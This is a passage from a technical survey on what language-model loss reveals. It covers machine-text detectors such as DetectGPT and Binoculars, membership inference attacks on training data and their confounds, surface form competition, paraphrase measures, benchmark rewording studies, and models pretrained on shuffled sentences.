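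The two brackets always have the same sign, so the sum can't be negative. For human text, the first bracket contains the probabilities that people would write *x* or *x̃*. A pair then adds to the sum if the version people are more likely to write is also more likely under the model, and subtracts from it if that version is less likely under the model. So human text can also have a positive gap, and the difference from machine text should shrink as models write more like people.

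### Faster successors

With 100 rewrites, DetectGPT has to run the suspected model 101 times for each passage. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing individual tokens. At each position, it keeps the preceding text unchanged and compares the log probability of the actual token with the average for alternatives drawn from a model's predictions. It then divides the total difference by its standard deviation. If the suspected model also supplies the alternatives, one run is enough.

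In that case the total difference, before the division, is the model's expected loss if it chose the words itself, minus its actual loss. For text sampled from the model, this is zero on average. For human text, it is below zero if people choose words that are less probable under the model than its own choices, so Bao and colleagues interpret curvature as a difference in word choice. The gap for text sampled from a model therefore depends on what makes the substitutions. It is positive when another program makes clumsier substitutions than the model would, and zero when the model makes them itself.

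Binoculars, a detector from 2024, also works without rewrites. It divides the loss on a text by the loss one model is expected to have on words drawn from a similar model's predictions.

### Neighbourhood comparison and membership inference

Membership inference means deciding, usually from a model's loss on a text, whether the text was in its training data. Researchers use it to look for leaks of private information, copyright violations and test questions in training sets. The simplest attack flags every text with a loss below some threshold. This wrongly flags some short or repetitive texts, which have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. A common correction is to subtract the loss of a reference model trained on similar text, but an attacker may have no such text.

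In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) subtract the average loss of close rewrites, which have nearly the same meaning, from the original text's loss. They reason that the text and its rewrites should be about equally likely in general, so a much lower loss on the original must come from training on it.

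Their rewrites are milder than DetectGPT's, changing only one word each. BERT generates the replacements. If "great" were blanked out in "The movie was great", BERT might well produce "bad", so the researchers leave the original word in place and randomly delete about 70% of the numbers that represent it. From the remaining numbers, BERT tends to produce a similar word. The researchers compare each text with its 100 best rewrites.

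The model under attack was the smallest GPT-2, after further training on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia excerpts. In each case, half of the collection served as training data and the other half as unseen text:

| AUC for telling trained from unseen text | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Compared with GPT-2 before the further training | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
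| Compared with 100 rewrites | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Compared with a model trained on matching data | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Comparing a text's loss with the losses of its rewrites identifies training texts clearly better than the loss alone. By AUC, the attack by Mattern and colleagues is still far behind a reference model trained on matching data. They call it competitive, but that is true only when hardly any false alarms are allowed. With one false alarm per 10,000 unseen texts, it caught 0.29% of the training texts from the news collection, compared with 0.16% for the reference model. In a set of 60,000 unseen texts, the threshold for that rate depends on just six texts.

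The attack is also less useful than its AUC of 0.79 suggests. When the threshold wrongly flagged 1% of unseen news summaries, the attack caught 8.3% of the training texts. If half of all candidates were training texts, about 89% of the texts it flagged would be training texts, but that share would fall to about 8% if only one candidate in 100 were a training text.

With five rewrites instead of 100, the attack caught only 3.0% at the same threshold. Changing two words in each rewrite instead of one halved its success, to 4.1%. One would expect this if each further substitution raises the loss for reasons unrelated to training.

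Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* that the attack and DetectGPT compute the same quantity. When they ran both with the same rewriting program and settings, the results were identical. An investigator therefore cannot tell from a large gap whether the model wrote the text or trained on it. The paper cites a study by Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) in which membership attacks often misclassified machine-written text as training data.

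### Attacks on pretraining data

Further training on a small collection of text favours the attack, whereas in pretraining a model goes through an enormous collection about once. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on seven kinds of text, using models of up to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family trained on the Pile. On six of the seven kinds, the neighbourhood comparison had an AUC between 0.465 and 0.520, about the same as guessing. It did better only on computer code from GitHub, with an AUC of 0.635 to 0.698. The other four attacks also stayed below 0.6 outside GitHub.

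They give two explanations. The first is that a single pass over so much data leaves little trace of any one text, and attacks were indeed more successful on models that had made more passes. The second is that unseen texts overlap with the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia passages also occurred in the training data.

This overlap can make an attack look much better than it is. Duan and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model with different sets of unseen text, and obtained these AUCs for the neighbourhood comparison:

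| Unseen text | Wikipedia | Physics, mathematics and related papers (ArXiv) | Medical papers (PubMed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out passages | 0.520 | 0.519 | 0.497 |
| Only passages with at most 20% overlap | 0.612 | 0.773 | 0.737 |

Both rows used the same model and attack, so the attack seemed to work only because of the choice of unseen passages. When the unseen text was Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards, the AUC similarly rose to 0.626, and that of the reference-model attack rose from 0.579 to 0.796. New articles contain new names and topics, so these scores partly measure the date of a text.

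*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested an attack on newer Wikipedia articles and older ones that the model had not trained on. The attack still told the two groups apart, so it could only have been detecting the difference in age. Its AUC on random subsets of the Pile ranged from 0.4 to 0.7, so it could appear to succeed because of the choice of subset alone. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined six sets of test texts that researchers had assembled after a model's release. In all six, a classifier that only counted words and never used the model could tell the supposed training texts from the others.

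Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, found that most attacks do not beat simple baselines by a statistically significant margin, but that a notable number of unusual texts can still be identified as in or out of the training data. Longer texts also made the task easier.

### The strongest recent results

Newer tests control for differences between the two groups of text. *CheckMIABench* (2026) takes a partly trained Pythia model and compares passages it has already been trained on with passages scheduled for later. Because the training order is random, the two groups should not differ in any other way. Attacks that don't use the model indeed fail to tell the groups apart, and attacks that do use it have limited success.

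*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports a best average AUC of 0.60 among the methods it compares on Duan and colleagues' test set. This average includes GitHub code, on which the loss alone reached an AUC of 0.76 to 0.84 in the tests by Koike and colleagues.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched training and unseen texts for the OLMo 2 models by word frequencies and, where possible, by date and quality. A word-counting classifier scored 0.50, no better than chance. Of 18 attacks designed to detect training text, the best two had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them divides a text's loss by its size after ordinary file compression. It scored 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on data from a later training stage that included curated mathematics problems. Using mismatched groups of text shifted AUCs by up to 0.42.

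Even 0.68 may be slightly too high. Of the unseen texts, Shi and colleagues kept only those that share fewer than 20% of their 13-token sequences with the training data, and Duan and colleagues showed that a similar filter inflates scores. A word-counting classifier would not detect that the remaining texts share few phrases with the training data.

Binoculars was the best method for detecting machine-written text in the comparison by Koike and colleagues. It had the best average on text from three open models. It also led by a wide margin on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, where it used other models as stand-ins because the generators' own probabilities are not public. These generators all date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current models. Binoculars also came first in membership inference, and across 15 methods the rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.66.

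The researchers trace this to a shared ideal score, the probability of a text under the model divided by its probability in human writing. Nobody can measure the second probability, so the average over rewrites serves as a rough substitute. For membership inference, however, their proof assumes the model has fitted its training data perfectly, so that a text's probability equals its share of that data. Such a model would give any unseen text a probability of zero, which would make the task trivial and is far from how real models behave.

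They also derive a limit on detection. If the model's average total loss on human passages exceeds the lowest possible average by *D*, no detector can beat guessing by more than √(*D*/8) in accuracy. This rules out very little in practice, since for a 200-token passage the limit matters only when the excess loss is below 0.01 per token.

### What the gap shows about wording

If a text and all its rewrites expressed exactly the same meaning *m*, the gap would depend on wording alone. The log probability of a text is then the log probability of its meaning plus that of its wording given the meaning. The first part is the same for every version and cancels:

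$$\ln p(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(\tilde{x}_i) = \ln p(x \mid m) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(\tilde{x}_i \mid m)$$

If a model gave every wording of a meaning the same probability, its gap would be zero on every text. DetectGPT's AUC of 0.95 is good evidence that real models are far from this, although DetectGPT's rewrites also change the meaning somewhat.

But a text can also have a lower loss than its edited copies because it is fluent, since writers choose words that fit and a program's substitutes usually fit less well. Chan and colleagues raised GPT-2's loss on human-written Wikipedia passages by replacing words with synonyms. This weakens Mattern and colleagues' assumption that only training on a text can make it much more likely than its edited copies.

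Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training passages with similar ones and applied a loss threshold that flags 10% of unseen passages as training data. It flagged only 2.3% to 2.5% of the altered passages, so the substitutions had evidently raised the loss by more than pretraining had lowered it. When they instead replaced a single token with a random one, the threshold flagged none of the passages. This effect is surprisingly large, since one very improbable token adds only about 0.05 to the average loss of a 250-token passage.

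Isolating the effect of memorization requires changing the training while keeping the text the same. Mattern and colleagues did this by training GPT-2 on the news summaries with a method that limits the influence of any single text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack caught 1.3% to 1.5% of the training texts instead of 8.3%. Most of the attack's earlier success must therefore have come from memorization.

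Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, compared the loss on the same wording with and without training on a much larger scale. They trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on random subsets of a web collection, so that each passage was in the training data of some models but not others. After a single pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on the size of the model. When a small model made two passes over half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. One pass therefore has a small but measurable effect on the loss for a passage's exact wording. A large gap in loss between a passage and its rewrite after ordinary pretraining more likely comes from the phrasing itself or from the passage occurring many times in the data.

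## Synonyms, changed syntax and paraphrase

A careful paraphrase changes the words or grammar of a text without changing its meaning, so it should be better than typos or shuffling for testing whether a model depends on wording or on meaning. But the loss on a paraphrase also depends on how common its phrasing is. Many supposed paraphrases change the meaning slightly, which could itself raise the loss.

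### How wordings share the probability of a meaning

Exact paraphrases differ in total loss only because of their wording, since they share the part of the loss that comes from the meaning. Suppose that half of all writers who want to make a certain point use the same 20-token sentence, and one in a thousand uses a less common sentence of the same length. A model that predicts both shares correctly has a total loss that is ln 500, or 6.2, higher on the less common sentence, even if it treats the two sentences as exactly equivalent in meaning. The difference is 0.31 per token, about as much as GPT-2's loss rose when Chan and colleagues replaced 5% of words with synonyms.

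Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave the effect its name. Probabilities add up to 1, so each valid wording of an answer takes probability away from the others. Their example is a question from a commonsense test: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The probabilities below are invented:

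| Answer | Among the options? | Probability after the question | Total loss | Probability after a neutral phrase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | no | 0.300 | 1.20 | 0.00100 | 300 |
| A bathtub | no | 0.200 | 1.61 | 0.00080 | 250 |
| Whirlpool bath | yes | 0.004 | 5.52 | 0.00002 | 200 |
| Puddle | yes | 0.006 | 5.12 | 0.00030 | 20 |
| Cup | yes | 0.003 | 5.81 | 0.00100 | 3 |
| Coffee cup | yes | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.00020 | 5 |

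The three bath answers have a combined probability of 0.504, which is 84 times that of "Puddle". If the model wrote its own answer, it would be far more likely to name a bath than a puddle. But a program that picks the most probable option picks "Puddle", because most of the probability of the right answer is on wordings that aren't in the list of options.

Holtzman and colleagues describe a similar case with OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). When asked for the most populous nation in North America, the model gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

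This competition can't always change the choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which it can't. Let *a* be the probability of the most likely option, *b* that of the runner-up, and *r* the total for all strings that aren't options. Even if all those strings were synonyms of the runner-up, they and the runner-up would total only *b* + *r*. So if *r* is smaller than *a* − *b*, the choice can't change. In the bath example, *r* is 0.986 and *a* − *b* is 0.002, so the competition can easily decide the outcome. If a model instead gave its two leading options 0.60 and 0.20 and left 0.15 for strings outside the list, the competition couldn't change the choice.

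### A correction for common wordings

Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "? the answer is:". By this ratio, shown in the last column of the table, "Whirlpool bath" now beats "Puddle" by 200 to 20, and it scores nearly as well as "Bathtub" though it is a much rarer phrase. The logarithm of the ratio is how much the question lowers the loss on the answer. This is the same subtraction as in usable information, but for a single answer and without retraining the model.

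By Bayes' rule, for a question *x* and an answer *y*,

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}$$

Because the question is the same for every option, ranking the options by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by how probable each makes the question. The scored words are then the same for every option, and an option's wording matters only as context.

For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the accuracy on five of the tests was:

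| Test | Highest probability | Lowest loss per token | Ratio to neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

GPT-3 scores 33% on OpenBookQA without a correction for common wordings and 58% with it. A low probability for the right answer is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't know it. But the correction lowers the score on ARC Easy and HellaSwag, so wording isn't the only thing that distorts raw probabilities. The estimate of an answer's probability after the neutral phrase can also be unreliable, because many answers are extremely rare in GPT-3's training text, and any error in that estimate changes the ratio directly.

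### Plausible and implausible events

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) compared the probabilities of whole sentences. They assembled 1,215 pairs of sentences, one describing a plausible event and the other a less plausible one. In most pairs, the sentences differ only in who does what to whom, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both contain the same words, so a difference in probability can't come simply from one having rarer words.

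Five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), almost always gave a sentence describing a possible event a higher probability than one describing an impossible event. They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible and one was merely unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Some of these apparent errors may be good predictions, because writers don't report events in proportion to how often they happen and may find an unusual event more worth writing about.

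The researchers also put the sentences into the passive ("The laptop was bought by the teacher") and replaced their words with synonyms ("The instructor purchased the computer"). The models' scores generalised well from active to passive sentences, but less well to sentences with synonyms.

A passive sentence keeps the nouns and verb of the original, so a rare noun lowers the probability of both versions. The synonym versions replace all of these words, so the probabilities would change even for a model that recognised the sentences as equivalent. The synonyms are also less exact than the passives, since an instructor needn't be a schoolteacher and most kinds of computer aren't laptops. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the models recognise equivalent grammar better than equivalent words. Kauf and colleagues found that the scores depend on both plausibility and surface features.

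Comparing differences in loss would avoid much of this problem. For each wording, one can subtract the loss on the plausible sentence from the loss on the implausible one. Both sentences use the same words, so the effects of word frequency largely cancel. If the model's predictions follow the meaning, the difference should be similar whether the sentences use "teacher" and "laptop" or "instructor" and "computer".

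A model may assign lower perplexity to the correct sentence for an irrelevant reason. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes a check that compares correct and incorrect prompts in pairs and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the pivotal tokens, the ones that should decide between the two. Ideally, these tokens account for all of the difference. For paraphrases, a similar breakdown by token would show whether a rise in loss comes from one odd synonym or is spread over the whole sentence.

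### What counts as the same meaning

A change in loss measures sensitivity to wording only if the rewording preserves the meaning. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, count two sentences as paraphrases only if each follows from the other. Some pairs are still borderline. "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" implies that the bridge is finished, while "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" does not quite imply this. They accept the pair because most readers would understand both sentences the same way.

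Synonyms are especially unreliable substitutes because most words have several senses. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) points out that "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money, but not in one about tying up a boat. Using a more general word can preserve the meaning of one sentence and change that of another. "My dog is sick" means nearly the same as "My chihuahua is sick" when the speaker has one dog, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas may still like other dogs.

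Human labels don't guarantee equivalence either. The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus is a widely used set of sentence pairs from news articles, which human annotators labeled as paraphrases or not. In one accepted pair, one sentence says that a stock rose $2.11 to $21.51, and the other says that a company's shares rose $1.63 to $21.03. Liu and Soh found at least one mismatched name or quantity in 3,016 of the 3,900 accepted pairs, or 77%. They blame vague instructions to the annotators and the replacement of some names with generic tags. Differences in loss measured on these pairs would reflect changes in facts as well as wording.

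Liu and Soh also propose two measures for the size and kind of a rewording. Lexical deviation is the share of words that the sentences don't have in common, and word position deviation is how far the common words have moved on average:

$$\text{LD} = 1 - \frac{N_C}{N_A} \qquad\qquad \text{WPD} = \frac{1}{N_C}\sum_{w \in C}\left|\rho_1(w) - \rho_2(w)\right|$$

Here *C* is the set of words that occur in both sentences, *N<sub>C</sub>* is its size, and *N<sub>A</sub>* is the number of different words in the two sentences together. Forms such as "buy" and "bought" count as one word. The position ρ runs from 0 for the first word of a sentence to 1 for the last. (When a word occurs more than once, the measure uses the nearest occurrence in the other sentence, averages over the occurrences, and takes the larger of the results from the two directions.)

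For three rewordings of "The teacher bought the laptop", the measures give:

| New sentence | Meaning | Word edit distance | Lexical deviation | Word position deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructor purchased the computer | nearly the same | 3 | 0.86 | 0 |
| The laptop was bought by the teacher | the same | 4 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| The laptop bought the teacher | reversed | 2 | 0 | 0.38 |

The synonyms and the passive have similar edit distances, but the two deviations show that the synonyms change the words while the passive mainly changes their order. Neither edit distance nor the deviations detect that the last sentence is absurd, so researchers need a separate check of meaning.

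*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software library of 68 text edits and uses a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether they preserve meaning. Across 313 pairs of original and edited texts, the model judged the meaning unchanged for all layout edits, but for only 74% of edits to words, which include typos and dropped words as well as synonyms, and 15% of edits that change the content on purpose. Tran also reports how much each edit changed the text, since a judge could score well by approving nearly identical strings.

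The judge can accept rewrites that change the meaning. For example, it accepted one that turns "What is the capital of France" into a question that begins "Why did the capital of France". A judge may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the paraphrases, particularly if they are the same model.

For *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of reasoning problems and had each one validated by hand. They deliberately allowed a paraphrase to differ in meaning from the original, as long as the logic of the problem and the right answer stayed the same. For example, if a problem asks whether "The man got a discount" makes it more likely that he is smiling, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" is an acceptable rewording. Such paraphrases are suitable for testing a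 model's answers but not for measuring how its loss responds to rewording, because the added facts, here the coupon and the 10%, also affect the loss.

### Reworded test questions and 23 models

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, reworded three tests in two ways and gave them to 23 models, from a Gemma model with 0.3 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B. For the synonym version, they told Llama-3.3-70B to replace words throughout each question but keep the meaning and technical terms. For the syntax version, a program analysed the grammar of each sentence and chose a suitable change, such as active to passive or "gave him the book" to "gave the book to him". Llama then made the change in the main clause only.

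The average drop in score was:

| Test | Measure | Synonyms | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: 15,858 multiple-choice questions | accuracy in percentage points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD: 1,000 questions about given passages | word overlap with the right answer, in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA: 135 questions on clinical cases | points out of 50, marked by a language model | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Replacing words with synonyms caused a highly significant drop in MMLU scores for 22 of the 23 models. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence.

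The paper's example gives reason to doubt this. A question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has "Hierarchy of needs" as its right answer. The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of psychological theories, and a student who knew them well might hesitate over the new wording too. The researchers told Llama to preserve technical terms, but don't report having people or another model check that it did.

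SQuAD allows a better comparison because the researchers kept the answer in the passage unchanged. On SQuAD, the drop with synonyms is only a quarter larger than the drop with syntax edits, whereas on MMLU it is almost five times as large. Much of the difference on MMLU may therefore come from altered answer options. The syntax edits were probably also smaller, since the program changed only main clauses and only where one of its rules applied.

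The effect of model size needs the same care. On MMLU, larger models lost more points, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of size. Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models can be more fragile. But a model that guesses has nothing to lose, and guessing gives 25% on a test with four options. As a share of each model's margin over guessing, the losses look different:

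| Model | Original accuracy | Drop with synonyms | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3, 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

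By this count, the larger Llama and Qwen models lose somewhat less than the smaller ones, and size makes no difference in the Gemma family. The shares are also fairly similar across all nine models. This could be because the synonyms made a fixed share of the questions unanswerable, or because the models are equally sensitive to wording. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost fewer points even before this adjustment.

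Kostić and colleagues also call leaderboards brittle. They compared the rankings on the original and reworded tests using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the order is identical and falls as more pairs of models swap order. It was 0.98 to 0.99 on MMLU, 0.87 to 0.93 on SQuAD, and 0.87 to 0.89 on AMEGA. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs swapped order. Individual models can still move several places, as GPT-4.1-Nano did when it fell from 8th to 12th on the synonym version of SQuAD. But many of the scores are close together, and the rankings still largely separate strong models from weak ones after rewording.

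### Paraphrases as a control

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that editing one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, also changes the wording, and that models may react to the wording alone, although researchers often attribute any change in the answer to the detail. The team swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions for which it should not matter, and a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, changing a similar number of tokens, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference is about seven questions.

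A fair comparison between an edit and a paraphrase requires that both change about the same amount of text. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens in 100 patient descriptions. Over that range, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a clinic visit. Comparing a one-word edit with a complete rewrite would therefore understate the edit's relative effect, and comparing a large edit with a light paraphrase would overstate it.

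The procedure measures the token edit distance of the targeted edit as a share of the original tokens. GPT-5.2 then writes paraphrases, with feedback on the distance, until one comes within 0.5 percentage points of that share. After 50 failed attempts, the program takes the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed that share. In one successful match, the gender edit changed one token out of 58, and the paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

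Matching works well for small edits and badly for large ones:

| Share of tokens changed by the targeted edit | Paraphrases within 0.5 points |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 153 of 157 |
| 5% to 20% | 47 of 47 |
| Over 20% | 43 of 196 |

Most of the large edits rewrote the patient's description in an uncertain tone ("maybe", "I think") or a colourful one ("really", exclamations). Some added so much text that the edit distance was several times the length of the original, which no natural paraphrase can match. Every paraphrase that failed to match the size of its targeted edit was too small. The targeted edits are therefore more likely to seem stronger than their paraphrases, which makes findings of no effect more convincing and findings of an effect less so.

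Yang and colleagues used the control to re-examine an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to gender and tone in medical advice. They ran 120 tests across four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions, five measures and both models. The edit had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase in only five tests, all of them for the colourful tone on the smaller model. The colourful tone changed 17 percentage points more of that model's answers about managing at home than the paraphrase did. Changing or removing the patient's gender had no detectable effect beyond that of paraphrase.

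The researchers also compared each edit with a weaker control, the model's own variation when it answered the same prompt repeatedly. By that standard, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases.

Some gender swaps do affect a model more than paraphrasing does. In short professional biographies, changing a man to a woman multiplied the odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.6 (a drop of 0.49 in log odds). The model was usually so confident that the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, so the effect barely shows in a count of changed answers. On the medical questions, a 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after paraphrasing, a small but statistically significant difference.

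Finding no effect is weaker evidence, because the tests on medical advice used only 100 descriptions. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and a real effect must then be larger to be detected.

Two edits with the same edit distance can also differ in how improbable they make the text, as Chan and colleagues showed by comparing chosen and random tokens. A stricter control would match both edit distance and the rise in loss on the edited text.

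### Loss on the question and quality of the answer

For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the total loss splits as

$$-\ln p(x, y) = -\ln p(x) - \ln p(y \mid x)$$

The choice among answers depends only on the last term. A rare phrasing can make the question much less probable without affecting the answer, provided the model interprets the question the same way. So a higher loss on a paraphrased question need not lead to a worse answer, and any link between the two must come from how models learn.

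Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, found that prompts with lower perplexity tended to give better results over a wide range of tasks. They started with a few handwritten prompts for each task and generated many variants by paraphrasing with GPT-3 and by translating into another language and back. They attribute the better results to the model's greater familiarity with text that resembles its training data.

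The result applies to reasonable prompts for the same task. A nursery rhyme may have a very low perplexity but will be useless as an instruction. The link is also a correlation across prompts that differ in other ways. A clumsy back-translation, for example, can have a high perplexity and also describe the task less clearly.

Later results on answer accuracy are consistent with the familiarity hypothesis but don't confirm it. Accuracy on MMLU fell in the version that made replacements such as "Anticipation-benefit" for "Expectancy-value". The new phrase is almost certainly less probable, but it is also a worse name for the theory. Kostić and colleagues didn't measure the loss on their reworded questions, so their data can't show whether models failed on the questions to which they assigned the lowest probability or on those that had lost a technical term.

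Average accuracy can also hide an effect of wording. Tran describes an edit that replaces words with others that people often confuse with them. The edit left each model's average accuracy on a science test almost unchanged, even though about fifty of the model's answers changed, because about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Such an edit very likely raises the loss on the question, but someone who compared only average loss with average accuracy would conclude that the added loss did no harm.

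Srikanth and colleagues offer a measure that detects these changes. Let θ be the share of paraphrases of one problem that a model gets right. The probability that it is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases is

$$P_C = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\theta(1-\theta)\right]$$

where the average runs over problems. Take a model with an accuracy of 80%. If it solves four fifths of the problems in every wording and fails on the rest in every wording, *P<sub>C</sub>* is 1. If it gets 80% of the wordings right for each problem, *P<sub>C</sub>* is 0.68, and all the variation in its results comes from the phrasing. At a *P<sub>C</sub>* of 0.90, the phrasing accounts for 0.05 of a total variance of 0.16, or about 31%. In their tests, consistency rose dramatically with pretraining but not with fine-tuning, and no model combined high accuracy with high consistency.

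## Training on sentences with altered word order

Researchers have trained models from scratch on sentences in orders that no speaker would use, to find out how much of what a model learns depends on normal word order. O'Connor and Andreas shuffled only the earlier part of each text and kept the predicted words in normal order. In the experiments below, the predicted words are also out of order, so a model may have to predict their order as well as the words themselves.

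### Shuffled sentences for RoBERTa

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the success of masked language models (those that fill in blanks, like BERT) comes from grammar and how much from knowing which words tend to occur together. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence.

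In the full shuffle, no word may stay in its original position. In three milder versions, a program picks random runs of two, three or four neighbouring words, glues each run together until no more runs fit, and then shuffles the runs along with the leftover words. A sentence about a genus of plants from the training text shows the results:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Normal | All species of "Datura" are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers. |
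| Runs of four | flowers. poisonous, species of "Datura" are All especially their seeds and |
| Runs of three | especially their seeds flowers. "Datura" are poisonous, All species of and |
| Runs of two | "Datura" are especially their flowers. seeds and of All species poisonous, |
| Single words | seeds and species of poisonous, "Datura" their are All flowers. especially |

Even the full shuffle has kept "seeds and" and "species of" together here, by chance.

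Three further models served as baselines. The first was trained on words drawn at random from the whole collection according to their frequency, so that words from the same sentence no longer occurred together. The second was trained on normal sentences but without information about word positions. The third had no pretraining.

### Pseudo-perplexity

Ordinary perplexity requires a model that predicts each word from the words before it, which a masked model doesn't do. Sinha and colleagues therefore used pseudo-perplexity. They hid one word of a sentence at a time and recorded the probability that the model gave to the hidden word. For a sentence *S* with |*S*| words,

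$$\text{pseudo-perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w \in S} \ln p(w \mid S_{\setminus w})\right)$$

where *S*<sub>∖*w*</sub> is the sentence without the word *w*. For a set of sentences, the average inside the exponential also runs over the sentences.

Pseudo-perplexity can be far lower than ordinary perplexity. If a left-to-right model gives "Los" a probability of 1/1000 and then "Angeles" a probability close to 1, its total loss on the text "Los Angeles" is 6.9. A masked model can predict "Los" from "Angeles" and "Angeles" from "Los", so its total loss is close to zero. Pseudo-perplexities are therefore comparable with one another but not with GPT-2's perplexities.

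The measure also makes shuffling look milder. When one word is missing from a shuffled sentence, the model only has to work out that word, and the rest of the sentence still gives good clues to it. The model never has to guess which of the remaining words comes next.

The normally trained model had the lowest pseudo-perplexity on normal sentences, and the models trained on shuffled text did much worse. On sentences with shuffled runs of two, three or four words, the best model was the one trained on shuffled runs of the same length. These models had evidently learned the kind of order in their training text. A model that ignored word order would have had the same pseudo-perplexity on every version of a sentence.

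The exception was fully shuffled text, where the model trained on such text did worse than another model. Sinha and colleagues don't explain this. Fully shuffled text has hardly any order to learn, so a model has to rely on knowing which words occur together, and it may learn this better from text that keeps some order.

### Small losses after fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on normal sentences from GLUE and from PAWS. In PAWS, a model decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases, and swapping two words can change the answer. The table also includes a test without fine-tuning, in which the model chooses the right form of a verb when another noun stands between the verb and its subject. Guessing gives 50% on that test.

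| Pretraining text | Inference between sentences | PAWS | Verb agreement, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled runs of four | 83.8% | 94.3% | 66.9% |
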